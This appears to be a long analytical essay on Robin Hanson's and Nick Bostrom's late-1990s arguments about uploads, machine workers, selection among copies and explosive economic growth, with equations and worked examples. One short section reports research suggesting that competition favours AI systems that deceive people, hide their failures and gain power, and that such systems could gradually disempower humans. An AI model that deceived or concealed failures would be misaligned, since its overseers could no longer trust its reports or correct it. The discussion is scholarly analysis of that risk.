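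In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose humour, love, games and art, because endless drudgery produces more. He doubted that play would survive as a way to prove one's quality, though animals and people both use display for this, as a peacock does with its tail. Uploads don't need to attract mates to copy themselves. An auditor could inspect a mind directly, much as lenders now check bank statements rather than Rolex watches. And many displays are worth little in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their own wealth.

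Bostrom's remedy was to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that enjoy life. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he concluded that only a singleton, a world order with a single power at the top, could make it work. He argued that we have no strong reason to rule out either scenario, though he did not claim that either was likely.

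### Must costly values lose?

Suppose Ann's and Beth's lineages start with equal wealth, which can double every month if they reinvest all their returns. Beth's lineage reinvests everything, while Ann's spends a tenth of its returns on music that does nothing for its work. After a year, Beth's lineage has 4,096 times its original wealth and Ann's has about 2,200 times. Ann's share of the total has fallen from half to 35%, though her lineage is much richer than when it started. Bostrom distinguished losing share in this way from running out of resources and dying. He thought losing share would still be a disaster, because the winners would take resources that others could have used for better lives.

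Once growth slows and wages reach subsistence, a small luxury that was cheap during the boom can determine whether a copy survives. A copy who earns only the $30,000 a year that it costs to run, but needs another $3,000 for music, soon runs out of savings and can no longer pay to keep running.

But Ann may still own capital, and economists have studied which owners keep their wealth. In his 1997 message, Hanson relied on a paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley in which the winners are patient, judge probabilities well and value wealth logarithmically. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007), a review of later research, reported that if people can trade claims on every possible event, survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs but not on attitudes to risk. A music lover who is as patient as Beth and judges probabilities as well can therefore keep her wealth, which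 depends on how much she spends, whether on music or anything else.

Real markets don't cover every event, which makes selection less predictable. Over-optimistic investors can push asset prices so high that sensible people save less and lose their share of wealth. Selection can also act only on behaviour that already exists. If the first people scanned all loved music, a love of music might last a long time among their copies.

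A lineage can also postpone its pleasures. Colonists who want to fill the galaxies with concert halls could expand at full speed and build the halls when there is nothing left to race for. The instructions for building them would add almost no weight to a probe. If they slowed it by one part in a billion, it would be 10 light-years behind after a journey of 10 billion light-years. Hanson accepted a version of this point in 2008. Leaving a few colonists behind at each star is so small a disadvantage that selection acts against it only weakly, and long after the frontier has passed, life in a region would depend on whatever those colonists happened to want.

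Bostrom gave several reasons not to rely on patient savers. More productive rivals might rob them or get laws changed in their own favour. Each person who wants a joyful future might leave others to pay for it. The savers' own values might also drift. Copying errors are the smallest source of drift, because software can check that a copy is identical before running it. But minds change as they learn, age and install new parts, and a society that banned all such change would stagnate. Bostrom suggested a "safety pact", in which an upload appoints a copy of itself to reverse any change that the original would have rejected.

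Such a pact might well protect Ann's love of music, but it would protect Beth's indifference to music equally well. Hanson lists stable values among the conditions for selection, so stability does not prevent it. If nobody's values ever change, competition selects among the people scanned at the start. If values change very quickly, no lineage keeps its advantage for long, and Ann's values disappear anyway. She can resist drift with good engineering, but she also needs secure property or rules that bind her competitors.

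Hanson has mostly answered people who dislike this future as he answered Hughes, by saying that he is making a forecast. He wrote in 2008 that the frontier colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in hard lives. In his 2021 blog post *On Evolved Values*, he argued that descendants of any kind, biological or artificial, will come to have a simple, abstract preference for having more descendants. He thought this would hold even among mobs that punished anyone who broke their norms, provided that the environment allowed enough selection. His argument therefore does not rule out Bostrom's remedy, since a world power could restrict who reproduces or make reproduction depend on something other than productivity.

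### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to designed AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Companies and armies under competitive pressure keep and copy the systems that bring results and drop the others. Hendrycks expected this to favour systems that replace human workers, deceive people and gain power. He proposed designing the systems' motives carefully, limiting what they may do, and setting up institutions that encourage cooperation. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the concern to whole economies, cultures and states in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

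Competition can favor cooperation and fairness. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) includes models in which both evolve when extra resources bring less and less benefit. It also argues that very advanced AIs are probably feasible and fitter than the societies that build them, and that those societies might give way to them. Cooperation among such AIs would not by itself protect anyone else.

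For now, people do most of the selecting among AI models. Developers decide which models to train further, and customers decide which to pay for, so they are more like Hanson's lenders than a natural environment. They can select against deceit when they can detect it, but when they can't, a system that hides its failures may sell better than one that reports them.

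## What happens to growth and wages when machines can do every job?

Hanson's argument about copies shows which way wages would move, but not how fast they would change or how fast the economy would grow. To calculate both rates, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* added machines that can do a human's job to the textbook growth model of Robert Solow and Trevor Swan. Hanson also wanted to explain how machines could raise wages for generations and later lower them. Horses went through both stages when carriages made them more useful and cars later replaced them.

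### The simplest model

In the model, the economy's yearly output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

L is labour, and M is ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them. K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. A is the general level of technology. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input. Hanson set α at .25, so 1% more labour adds about a quarter of 1% to output. He set β at .5 and γ at .02. The three add up to .77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Growth theorists often assume that output would at least double, but Hanson wanted a conservative estimate.

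Labour comes from two sources:

L = H + U,

where H is human labour and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to substitute for it. People either consume what the economy produces or turn it into capital:

Y = C + K' + P × (M' + U').

C is consumption, a prime marks the yearly increase in a stock, and P is the price of a computer. This price is the same for ordinary computers and machine workers, and it halves every two years. Machine workers are therefore possible from the beginning, but at first they cost too much for anyone to want one.

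### When a machine worker pays for itself

Someone who buys a computer gives up the interest on the money and also loses value as newer computers get cheaper. To be worth buying, the computer must earn

(I − ln'P) × P

a year, where I is the interest rate and ln' in front of a quantity means its growth rate. A price that halves every two years has a growth rate of about −35%, so at 5% interest a computer has to earn about 40% of its price each year.

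Suppose a lawyer earns $100,000 a year and a machine that can do her whole job costs $2 million. The machine would have to earn $793,000 a year to be worth buying, so nobody buys it. In Hanson's numbers, the lawyer's pay rises with output per person, by 2.8% a year, while the price of computers halves every two years. After about five and a half years, the machine costs $294,000 and has to earn $117,000 a year, the same as the lawyer. From then on, whenever wages exceed what a machine has to earn, investors build more machines until the gap closes. Humans and machines therefore get the same wage, and as long as the interest rate stays constant, that wage also halves every two years. A little over three years after her pay starts to fall, the lawyer earns less than the $40,000 she needs for food and rent.

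The model leaves out the cost of running a machine. In the earlier example of copied lawyers, energy, upkeep and space made up $10,000 of a copy's $30,000 annual cost. If those expenses didn't fall, wages would level off near $10,000 instead of dropping towards zero. That is still far too little for a human, but it would slow growth, because labour would stop getting cheaper.

The fall in wages also depends on which machines improve. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) analyzed a simplified version of Hanson's model. Wages fall when technology improves both the equipment that workers use and the robots that replace them. When it improves only the equipment, wages stop rising but do not fall. Hanson's own model rules out this second case because it sets a single price for computers that workers use and computers that replace them.

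### From 4.3% to 45% a year

The growth rate of output is the growth rate of technology plus the growth rate of each input multiplied by its exponent:

ln'Y = ln'A + α ln'L + β ln'K + γ ln'M.

During steady growth with a constant interest rate, ordinary capital has to grow as fast as output. If it grew faster, its return would fall below the interest rate and people would stop investing in it. Computers grow faster than output, by the rate at which their price falls, because buyers can accept a lower return from a cheaper machine. Putting these two facts into the equation gives

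ln'Y = (ln'A + α̃ ln'H − γ̃ ln'P) / (1 − β − γ̃).

Here α̃ is the exponent on labour that only humans supply, and γ̃ is the exponent on everything that computers supply. Before machine workers arrive, these are .25 and .02. Once machines can do every job, human labour becomes a negligible part of the total, so α̃ drops to 0 and γ̃ rises to .27.

Hanson assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. With ordinary computers, growth is (1% + .25 × 1.5% + .02 × 34.7%) / .48, or 4.3% a year. With machine workers, it is (1% + .27 × 34.7%) / .23, or 45%. These are instantaneous rates, so 45% compounds to about 57% over a year.

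| Case | α̃ | γ̃ | Growth per year | Output doubles in | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers only | .25 | .02 | 4.3% | 16 years | doubles in 25 years |
| Machines do every job | 0 | .27 | 45% | 18 months | halves in 2 years |
| Humans keep a .05 share | .05 | .22 | 31% | 27 months | doubles in 28 months |

The formula's numerator grows fivefold because computers now matter far more and improve much faster than anything else. The denominator is roughly halved because most inputs can now grow along with output instead of being limited by human population growth. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, pointed to the same two causes and noted that technology in the model doesn't improve any faster when the economy grows faster.

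Nearly all of the predicted speed-up depends on computer prices continuing to fall at the pace of the 1990s after computers have come to dominate the economy. If prices never fell, the formula would give 2.9% growth before machine workers and 4.3% after them. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, growth with machine workers would be about 25%.

The result is also sensitive to the exponents. When Hanson raised all three by 20% and lowered general technological progress to keep present growth about the same, the doubling time with machine workers fell below six months. The exponents then sum to .92, and if they summed to 1, the denominator would be zero after the transition and the model would have no steady growth rate. Hanson thought readers should not reject growth this fast out of hand, partly because his separate projection from economic history pointed to a similar change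 around 2025.

The number of machine workers grows even faster than output, at about 80% a year, doubling roughly every ten months. Output per worker, counting humans and machines together, therefore halves every two years, which is the Malthusian part of the model. Humans could still do very well if they kept a fixed fraction of all capital, since their income per person would then double about every 19 months.

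### Work that only humans can do

Hanson allowed that people might pay extra for services from a real human, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. In the table's last case, such work keeps a .05 share of output. Growth slows from 45% to a still very fast 31%. The effect on wages is much larger, because human pay rises with total output instead of falling with computer prices.

If labour's share fell from .25 to .05 all at once, wages would drop by four-fifths and take about five and a half years of the new growth to recover. After that, humans would earn far more than they ever had. Whether wages end up near zero or higher than ever depends on how much people prefer to be served by humans, which nobody can measure in advance. Hanson chose .05 only as an illustration. Trammell and Korinek also concluded in their 2025 revision that wages could rise or fall.

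Another variation lets people choose their hours. Each person gets satisfaction from consumption, from leisure and from work itself, in the form

(εY + Y_L × l)^ξ × l^κ × (1 − l)^ζ,

where l is the fraction of time spent working, Y_L is the wage, and ε is the person's fixed share of total output. The exponents ξ, κ and ζ weigh consumption, work and leisure. Suppose consumption and work each have a weight of 1 and leisure has a weight of 2. Someone who lives entirely on wages works half the time. If wages become negligible, she works a third of the time, purely because she likes it. Hours are steady both before and after the transition, so the growth formula still holds.

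### When technology improves with experience

Doug Bailey, who had suggested an endogenous model to Hanson, also doubted that diminishing returns would last in an economy whose capital was mostly knowledge. Hanson's variation uses "learning by doing", in which producers improve their methods through practice. General technology rises with all past output, raised to the power φ. Computer prices fall with the total of past computer use, raised to the power ψ. The growth formula becomes

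ln'Y = α̃ ln'H / (1 − β − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ)).

The division by 1 − ψ reflects a feedback: cheaper computers lead people to use more of them, which adds experience and makes them cheaper still. (An intermediate step printed in the paper leaves this feedback out, but the final formula includes it.)

Hanson chose φ = .23 and ψ = .89 to reproduce 4.3% growth and computer prices that halve every two years. He then let machines take over a very small part of human work, lowering α̃ from .25 to .241. This shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, whereas in the exogenous model it falls only to 14 years. When α̃ reaches .24, the denominator of the growth-rate formula turns negative, so the model has no steady growth rate and growth keeps accelerating.

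Some of these figures depend on rounding. With φ and ψ exactly as printed, the doubling time at .241 is about 15 months, not 13. If ψ is .88, an α̃ of .24 still allows steady growth, at 18% a year. But steady growth then ends at an α̃ of about .238, so the rounding hardly changes how much human work machines can take over before growth runs away.

A larger uncertainty is how much technological progress comes from experience. Hanson's ψ implies that computer prices fall by 46% every time accumulated use doubles, and his calibration attributes all technological progress to experience. If experience accounted for only half of both kinds of progress, and the rest came from outside the model, steady growth would not give way to runaway growth until α̃ fell to about .06. Machines would then have to take over nearly four-fifths of labour's share, instead of about a twenty-fifth.

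Hanson relied on the exogenous version anyway. He told another subscriber, J. Maxwell Legg, that he wanted something closer to a lower bound on growth. He added that he was not looking for the most realistic model, because more realistic models are more complex and therefore harder to compare and evaluate.

### Taking over one job at a time

In the simplest model, computers stay in a small sector until they can suddenly compete for every human job. Hanson thought this unrealistic, so his second model replaces the single kind of labour with a continuous range of jobs, θ, running from 0 to 1:

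ln Y = ln A + β ln K + ρ ∫ ln f(θ) dθ.

Each job θ contributes f(θ) = a(θ)h(θ) + m(θ), where h is human labour, m is computer labour, and a(θ) is how many computers it takes to match one human at that job. The exponent ρ applies to all jobs together. Work on each job makes work on the others more valuable, so a computer that takes over document searches raises the value of good negotiators.

Hanson arranged the jobs in order of human advantage. Computers do all the jobs up to a border, b, and humans do the rest. At the border, hiring a human costs the same as hiring the computers that would replace her, so the human wage equals a(b) times what one computer has to earn. The wage also equals ρ(1 − b)Y/H, so it rises with output per person but falls as the share of jobs left to humans shrinks.

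In Hanson's example, machines go from doing 25% of jobs to doing 75% in only four years. He supposed that the human advantage is three times as large at the second border as at the first, and that computer prices halve every two years. The change in wages then follows in two steps:

- **From the cost of computers:** the human advantage at the border triples while computer prices fall to a quarter, so the wage falls to three-quarters of its starting level.
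- **From the jobs that remain:** the humans' share of jobs falls to a third of what it was, so for wages to fall only to three-quarters, output per person must rise 2.25 times, or about 22% a year.

The example assumes 22% growth. With slower growth, the transition would take longer and wages would fall further. If output per person kept growing by 2.8% a year, machines would need nearly six years to go from 25% to 75% of jobs, and wages would end at about 39% of their starting level. The human advantage matters at least as much. If it rose thirtyfold between the two borders instead of threefold, the transition would take about eight years even with 22% growth, and wages would rise by 75%.

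Wages after that depend on how much better humans are at the last jobs they hold. If there is a limit to how much better humans are at any job, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If the advantage keeps growing without limit, and quickly enough, wages can keep rising even as humans do a smaller and smaller part of the work.

Hanson also derived a growth equation for this model:

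(1 − β − γ) ln'Y = ln'A + α ln'H − γ ln'P − α ln'α − (α + γ) ln'a.

Here α is ρ(1 − b) and γ is ρb, so both change as the border moves. The term with ln'α adds to growth while machines are taking over jobs. According to Hanson, the last term slows growth when the human advantage at the border rises rapidly. That term appears to be an error. It drops out when one derives growth directly from the production function, because each job passes from humans to computers when both do it at equal cost.

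The correction favours Hanson's example. This calculation uses the simplest model's numbers and assumes a constant interest rate and a human advantage that rises by the same percentage from each job to the next. Without the last term, total output grows by about 27% a year when machines do half the jobs, which fits the four-year transition well. Including the term lowers growth to below 8%, and the transition would take longer.

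A third model separates hardware from software. A job can use human labour h with education e, or computer hardware m with software s:

f = a h^σ e^(1−σ) + m^σ s^(1−σ).

In the model, only hardware gets cheaper especially fast, while software and education cost as much per unit as other capital. A single border again separates human jobs from computer jobs, and the conclusions about wages and population still hold. Cheaper software would be modeled as a human advantage that shrinks over time.

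### Which assumptions matter most

Hanson assumed that capital never wears out and that people can make any kind of it and put it to work instantly. Real machines break and factories take years to build, which would slow the transition and makes the four-year example look optimistic. It would not change the 45%, because in steady growth each stock of capital has to grow as fast as output, however quickly it wears out. Using a similar model, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that even investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly.

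A constant interest rate is a strong assumption, but Hanson needed it only while growth is steady, so the rate can settle at a new level after the transition. He suggested savers with logarithmic preferences, who are willing to postpone consumption if the return is high enough. If they discount the future by 2% a year, they will demand about 47% interest once their consumption grows by 45% a year. A machine then has to earn about twice as much for each dollar of its price as it did at 5% interest. The climb in interest rates would hold wages up for a while, in effect postponing their fall by about two years.

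The model omits new kinds of jobs, which matters more for wages than for growth. New jobs would change little for human workers if machines could also do them, but jobs that only humans could do would keep α̃ above zero. The case with a .05 share shows that even a small amount of such work can make a large difference to wages.

### Slaves, owners and customers

The equations support Hanson's claim, in a reply to Joe Jenkins on the Extropians list, that he had not assumed slavery. Whoever pays for a machine worker needs to recover the money from its earnings, either through loan repayments if the machine owns itself or by taking its pay if it has an owner. In both cases, investors add machines until the wage equals (I − ln'P) × P, so growth, wages and population are the same.

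Jenkins's other doubt, that minds might not accept thousands of copies of themselves, threatens the model more. Growth of 45% a year requires a workforce that doubles every ten months. If too few minds agreed to copying, or governments restricted it, wages would fall less and growth would rise less.

Mike Lorrey, another subscriber, insisted that slavery would make a difference to humans, who would become an aristocracy living on the machines' unpaid work. He imagined a workforce half human, earning $30,000 each, and half machine, earning nothing. The average wage would be $15,000, though no human had lost anything. He thought human pay should even rise, because people would become more productive by managing machines. Lorrey read the paper as predicting poverty for all, but Hanson answered that he had said no such thing. His results were consistent with humans getting all of the consumption,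 or only as much per head as the machines.

Lorrey's arithmetic is correct, but the humans he describes can't keep their $30,000 wages in Hanson's model, because the machines can do the managing too. The humans would have to own the machines to live as aristocrats.

Ownership was also the main issue in a later objection. In a 2009 blog post, *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines*, the software entrepreneur Martin Ford argued that the economy could not grow rapidly while wages fell, because workers are also the customers. If most people lost their pay, consumption would collapse, businesses would have no reason to invest, and the shares that were supposed to replace wages would lose their value.

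In the model, income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of capital, who spend it or invest it, so total demand doesn't fall. With the savers described above, investment rises from about 36% of output to about 74%. Consumption becomes a much smaller share, but it also grows by 45% a year, so businesses have future customers to invest for. Ford's objection is stronger for the first few years. Hanson's economy always employs everyone and adjusts at once, so it cannot have a slump in which workers have lost their jobs and investors are too frightened to spend.

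Yudkowsky complained that the paper ignored war. He wrote in October 1998 that changes this fast "would shatter national economies like glass" and would probably end in the violent death of a significant fraction of mankind. Hanson doubted that faster technological change makes wars worse, because technology was already changing much faster than it had a thousand years earlier and wars were not clearly worse. He also saw no conflict between predicting wars and his own predictions about growth, wages and population. But a war on the scale Yudkowsky feared would destroy capital and could interrupt the fall in computer prices, and that fall accounts for nearly all of the growth Hanson predicted.

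## Could a new technology start explosive growth by itself?

Hanson wrote *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998) for technology enthusiasts who expected some invention to set off a "singularity", by which he meant a period of extremely rapid economic growth. He thought this was possible in principle, but found it hard to see how any single technology could do it. Better technology improves the available investments, but the return that people require before they will invest depends mostly on human impatience, which technology doesn't change. He had already given the Extropians the core of this argument in March, in a message titled *Why growth may stay slow* (Hanson, 1998). Three months after the article, he announced a model in which machine workers raise growth to 45% a year, a jump that the article had made look unlikely.

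### What savers require

Hanson treated growth as the result of a market for investment capital. Savers supply more capital when the return is higher, and demand comes from projects of every kind, including training and research. The market return is the return on the marginal project, which is the worst one that investors still fund.

For the supply side he used a standard rule about savers:

r = p + a × g.

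Here r is the yearly return that savers require, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and p is savers' impatience. He put p at 3%, which means they value a dollar today as much as two dollars in 23 years. The number a measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. He set it to 1, the logarithmic attitude to wealth that he expected evolution to favour. In 1995 consumption per person was growing by about 2% a year, so savers required a return of 5%.

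Population growth, n, adds another 1.4 percentage points to the growth of total output, so the required return is always 1.6 percentage points higher than output growth.

Investors don't receive everything their projects produce, because other people copy their ideas. If capital yields A in total and investors get a fraction i of that, their return is i × A. If a fraction s of the world's capital goes into making more capital, output grows by s × A. Since the return has to exceed growth, s must stay below i. Putting the pieces together gives the supply curve:

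A = (p − a × n) / (i − a × s).

As s approaches i, the denominator approaches zero and the curve rises towards infinity. The table lists points on the curve with population growth held at 1.4%.

| Saving, as a share of its limit | Return savers require | Growth of output | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 43 years |
| 68% (1995) | 5% | 3.4% | 20 years |
| 80% | 8% | 6.4% | 11 years |
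| 90% | 16% | 14% | 5 years |
| 95% | 32% | 30% | 2.3 years |
| 99% | 160% | 158% | 5 months |

On the flat part of the curve, Hanson's slow mode, better technology mainly makes people save more and hardly changes the return. By his estimates, saving doubled from 34% to 68% of its limit between 1825 and 1995, while the required return rose only from 3.8% to 5%. On the steep part, the fast mode, people already invest nearly all they can, limited only by the world's wealth, so further improvements in technology raise returns and speed up growth.

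### Why a very profitable invention can leave growth unchanged

Suppose the world has $1,000 billion invested in projects that return 5%, or $50 billion a year. Somebody then invents a new kind of factory. The world has room for only $20 billion worth of these factories, but they return 50%, or $10 billion a year. If the first investors could keep that return, the world's average return would rise from 5% to 5.9%.

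They usually can't, because nobody owns the right to be first. Ten equally good firms might each spend $20 billion trying to win the market, knowing that only one will succeed. Together they spend $200 billion to earn $10 billion a year, a return of 5%. The other $800 billion still earns $40 billion, so the world earns $50 billion a year, as before.

Hanson emphasised competition over when to start a project more than competition over how much to spend. A project gets more attractive as technology improves and markets grow, so everyone would gain more if they all waited. But anyone who waits loses to a rival who starts as soon as the project promises an ordinary return. Microsoft had excellent investments in the 1990s because it controlled PC operating systems, but it had won that control in an open contest, and its competitors tried harder because they could see how valuable control would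 be.

This argument is too strong for inventions that a patent or a secret protects for decades, and a race isn't pure waste if the losers learn things that other people can use. Customers may also be much better off with the new factories, since the argument is only about returns and growth rates. But it explains why spectacular profits in one industry are poor evidence of faster growth. A technology that opened up a vast number of projects paying slightly more than 5% would do more for growth than one that opened up a few paying 50%.

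### What a technology would have to do

For the economy to grow 14% a year, even the worst funded project has to return 16%, with people saving about a third more than in 1995. Hanson considered this the hardest condition to meet. The technology must improve almost every form of capital, because production needs many things at once, including land, energy, specialised workers, distribution and regulatory approval. Any of these that improves much more slowly than the rest becomes a bottleneck.

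Investment must also benefit people other than the investors, so that i is less than 1. Some investments harm other people instead, such as an advertising campaign that only takes customers from a rival. If i were 1.2 for the whole economy, growth could not exceed 8% even if people devoted all their capital to making more capital.

Population growth must stay below 3% a year, roughly twice its level at the time, or the gap between the required return and the growth of output disappears. (Hanson's appendix prints this inequality the wrong way round, and a formula labelled as growth per person actually gives total growth. His table agrees with the correct versions.)

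He added that saving must be "carefully balanced" near its limit. In his model, the market produces this balance, because people save almost as much as they can when even the worst projects pay extremely well.

### Which technologies pass?

In the article itself, Hanson discussed only computers and nearly free electricity, and concluded that neither could start explosive growth by itself. Most of what consumers pay for electricity covers transporting it, so free generation would have only a minor effect at first. The price of computers was falling very fast, but the cost of training people to understand both computers and a particular business was not. In the production model he posted in September, a hundred times as many ordinary computers would raise output by only about 10%. That month, in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998), he pointed out that processors had become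 vastly faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of progress.

Hanson did not mention nanotechnology, uploads or AI in the June article, but he had expressed views on all of them elsewhere. In a debate with Drexler published in 1994, he doubted that a transition to nanotechnology would be as sudden as Drexler feared. The bottleneck argument supports his doubt. Machines that build cheaply from individual atoms might make equipment nearly free, but a firm would still have to find engineers, lawyers, a site and a permit. That same year, however, he wrote that uploads could bring a "sharp transition".

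Hanson explained the difference on 27 September 1998, in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument* (Hanson, 1998). His best guess was that slow growth in the labour force was holding the economy back, and that uploads or AIs would remove this limit. He said it might be worth working this out in an ordinary growth model, and announced one three days later.

Another subscriber, Max Rasmussen, suggested that better education might raise production ten to a hundred times without any new kind of worker. Hanson answered that Rasmussen was describing an amount of growth, while he was asking what could change the rate. People were already working hard to improve education, and he saw no reason to expect faster progress than before. A tenfold gain spread over a century adds only about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth.

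Hanson gave the fullest version of the test in a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney forwarded to the Extropians' list. New energy sources and space colonies could not easily transform growth, he wrote, because people spend only a small part of their budgets on energy and land. About 70% of world income goes to human labour. (His growth model gives labour a smaller share because it counts education as capital.) In a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he argued that labour limits growth because factories can double the stock of equipment in weeks or months, but nobody can double the number of workers that fast. If factories could make substitutes for nearly all workers, standard theory would allow the whole economy to double every month or so.

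### The estimate of a century and a half

Even if no single technology is enough, many ordinary ones together might slowly push the economy up the supply curve. Hanson used growth figures for four dates to estimate how far it had already moved. Saving was at 13% of its limit in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. The share has risen by about a fifth of a percentage point a year since 1825, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2055, 90% around 2105 and nearly 100% around 2150. Growth would speed up well before saving neared its limit, since the supply curve implies growth of about 6% when saving is at 80% and 14% when it is at 90%.

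Four points make a weak trend, especially as the 1750 figures cover two countries and the 1825 figures seven. The date also depends heavily on how impatient people are, which Hanson inferred from evolutionary theory and a rough match with observed returns. The line since 1825 reaches its limit around 2060 if savers discount the future by 2% a year instead of 3%, and around 2240 if they discount it by 4%.

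The model also doesn't require saving to keep rising. If population growth fell to 0.5% and consumption per person kept growing by 2%, saving would drop back to 50% of its limit, its level in 1905. Hanson called the outcome possible but not obvious, and he worried about how little anyone knew about i.

The journal meant to test such claims in public. Bostrom (1998) announced the issue on 14 June in *Volume 2 of the JTH!* and asked competent readers to send notes for an open peer commentary. The journal's copy of Hanson's article ends with the heading for that commentary and nothing below it.

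Hanson's article would have benefited from the kind of criticism he gave Moravec's article on computer hardware in the first volume. Moravec had argued that AI advances as fast as researchers get faster computers. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked why, in that case, one shouldn't fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked out an example with a fixed budget, in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14. But he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time, and he admitted that other bottlenecks would appear under extreme conditions.

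### Can both forecasts be right?

By the end of September, Hanson had a model in which one kind of technology multiplies growth tenfold, and his reading of economic history suggested a jump within decades. He still referred the Extropians to the June article in April 1999, when they discussed saving in a fast-growing economy. But he moved further toward expecting a jump over these two years, and in March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000), he said he now basically predicted a singularity within the next century.

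Finney (2004) forwarded Hanson's 2004 essay in *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* and asked how Hanson could think it so hard for one technology to move the economy into a new mode, yet predict that uploads or some other computer technology would do it.

The two papers agree about how savers behave. At 45% growth, the June supply curve gives a required return of about 47%, almost the same as the September model gives for savers with logarithmic preferences. Such an economy would be saving about 97% of its limit, well into the fast mode. The papers disagree about demand, specifically whether one technology can make even the worst project in the world return 47%.

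Machine workers are a much better candidate for starting explosive growth than electricity or ordinary computers. In June, one of Hanson's main examples of a bottleneck was a shortage of trained people, which machine workers would remove in every industry at once. He had also asked anyone who believed in a special technology to explain in standard economic terms how it would meet his conditions, and his September model was an attempt to do that. The date of 2150 can therefore be read as a forecast for a world that never gets machine workers. His statement that no single technology was likely to start fast growth can't be limited to such a world, because he didn't exempt uploads or AI, even though he had written about uploads four years earlier.

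Uploads also violate two of the June assumptions. Hanson held the supply curve fixed because he expected future investors to be about as patient as present ones, but his argument about selection implies that copies would be more patient and save more. He also required population growth to stay below 3%, but machine workers in the September model multiply far faster. If we count them as people, consumption per head falls. In June, Hanson had defined an economic singularity as very fast growth in consumption per head, so the September economy has one only for humans who own a share of the capital.

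The other bottlenecks are harder to reconcile with the September model, which leaves out the delays they would cause. In June, Hanson warned that slow physical processes could hold up an economy however fast its computers ran, and that the world takes a long time to absorb even a very useful technology. Cheap machine workers would still need sites, materials, permits and time for experiments.

A further bottleneck would slow growth in his September equation. If a fifth of output (an exponent of .2) depends on things nobody can make more of, and this share is taken from ordinary capital's, growth with machine workers falls from 45% to 24% a year. That is still several times faster than any growth in the historical record. But the equation lets plentiful inputs partly make up for scarce ones. If nothing can substitute for the slowest input, such as a test that takes five years however many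 machines are available, growth eventually slows to the pace of that input, and replacing every worker would not bring an explosion.

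## Does the history of economic growth point to another jump?

Theory alone cannot show how much bottlenecks would hold back an economy of machine workers, but Hanson also had historical evidence that did not depend on knowing what would cause a jump. Growth in the world economy has sped up enormously at least twice, with farming and with industry. On 27 September 1998, Hanson told the Extropians that this record was the strongest case he had heard for something like a singularity. Earlier that month, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), he had asked what the next acceleration would look like if it resembled the previous ones. He treated history as a series of *growth modes*, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate.

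### Two million years in 54 points

Economic historians have direct estimates of world output for only the last century or two. Brad De Long extended them back to one million BC by inferring income per head from population growth, since the two tend to rise together in poor societies. Hanson replaced De Long's three oldest population figures, which he considered forty-year-old speculation, with newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC, based on genetic evidence, and half a million around 750,000 BC. By the May 2000 revision he had 54 data points, with output measured as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

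For comparison, Hanson added an earlier growth mode, the growth of animal brains. Over 550 million years, the mass of the largest animals doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these rates imply that the largest brains doubled every 34 million years. He included brains because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

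### Sharp and smooth transitions

The simplest way to combine growth modes is to add them up. Each mode grows at its own constant rate, and a faster one that starts very small eventually outgrows the rest. Hanson got a good fit by adding four modes, which double every 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. He could identify three of them as hunting, farming and industry, but the 58-year mode had no obvious meaning. It seemed to be needed only because a plain sum cannot produce a transition as slow as the one from farming to industry.

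He therefore replaced the sum with a form that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

Here x is the contribution of the old mode, y is the contribution of the new one, and the power a sets how abruptly one gives way to the other. If a is 1, this is the plain sum. If a is extremely large, output equals whichever contribution is larger, and growth switches instantly from the old rate to the new. In general, the growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is

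w = y^a / (x^a + y^a).

When a is small, w rises slowly even while y grows very fast. (Hanson wrote that the two growth rates add together when a is 0, but the formula gives their average in that limit.) The new mode's weight takes about 6.3/a of its own doubling times to rise from 10% to 90%. For farming, Hanson estimated a at 2.4, so the change took fewer than three doublings, or about 2,400 years. For industry, he estimated 0.094, so the change took about 67 doublings, or 430 years.

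Hanson took a power above 1 to mean that the new mode substitutes for the old, and a power below 1 to mean that the two complement each other. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry gave farmers better technology.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
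| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 155 times | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 245 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times | .094 |

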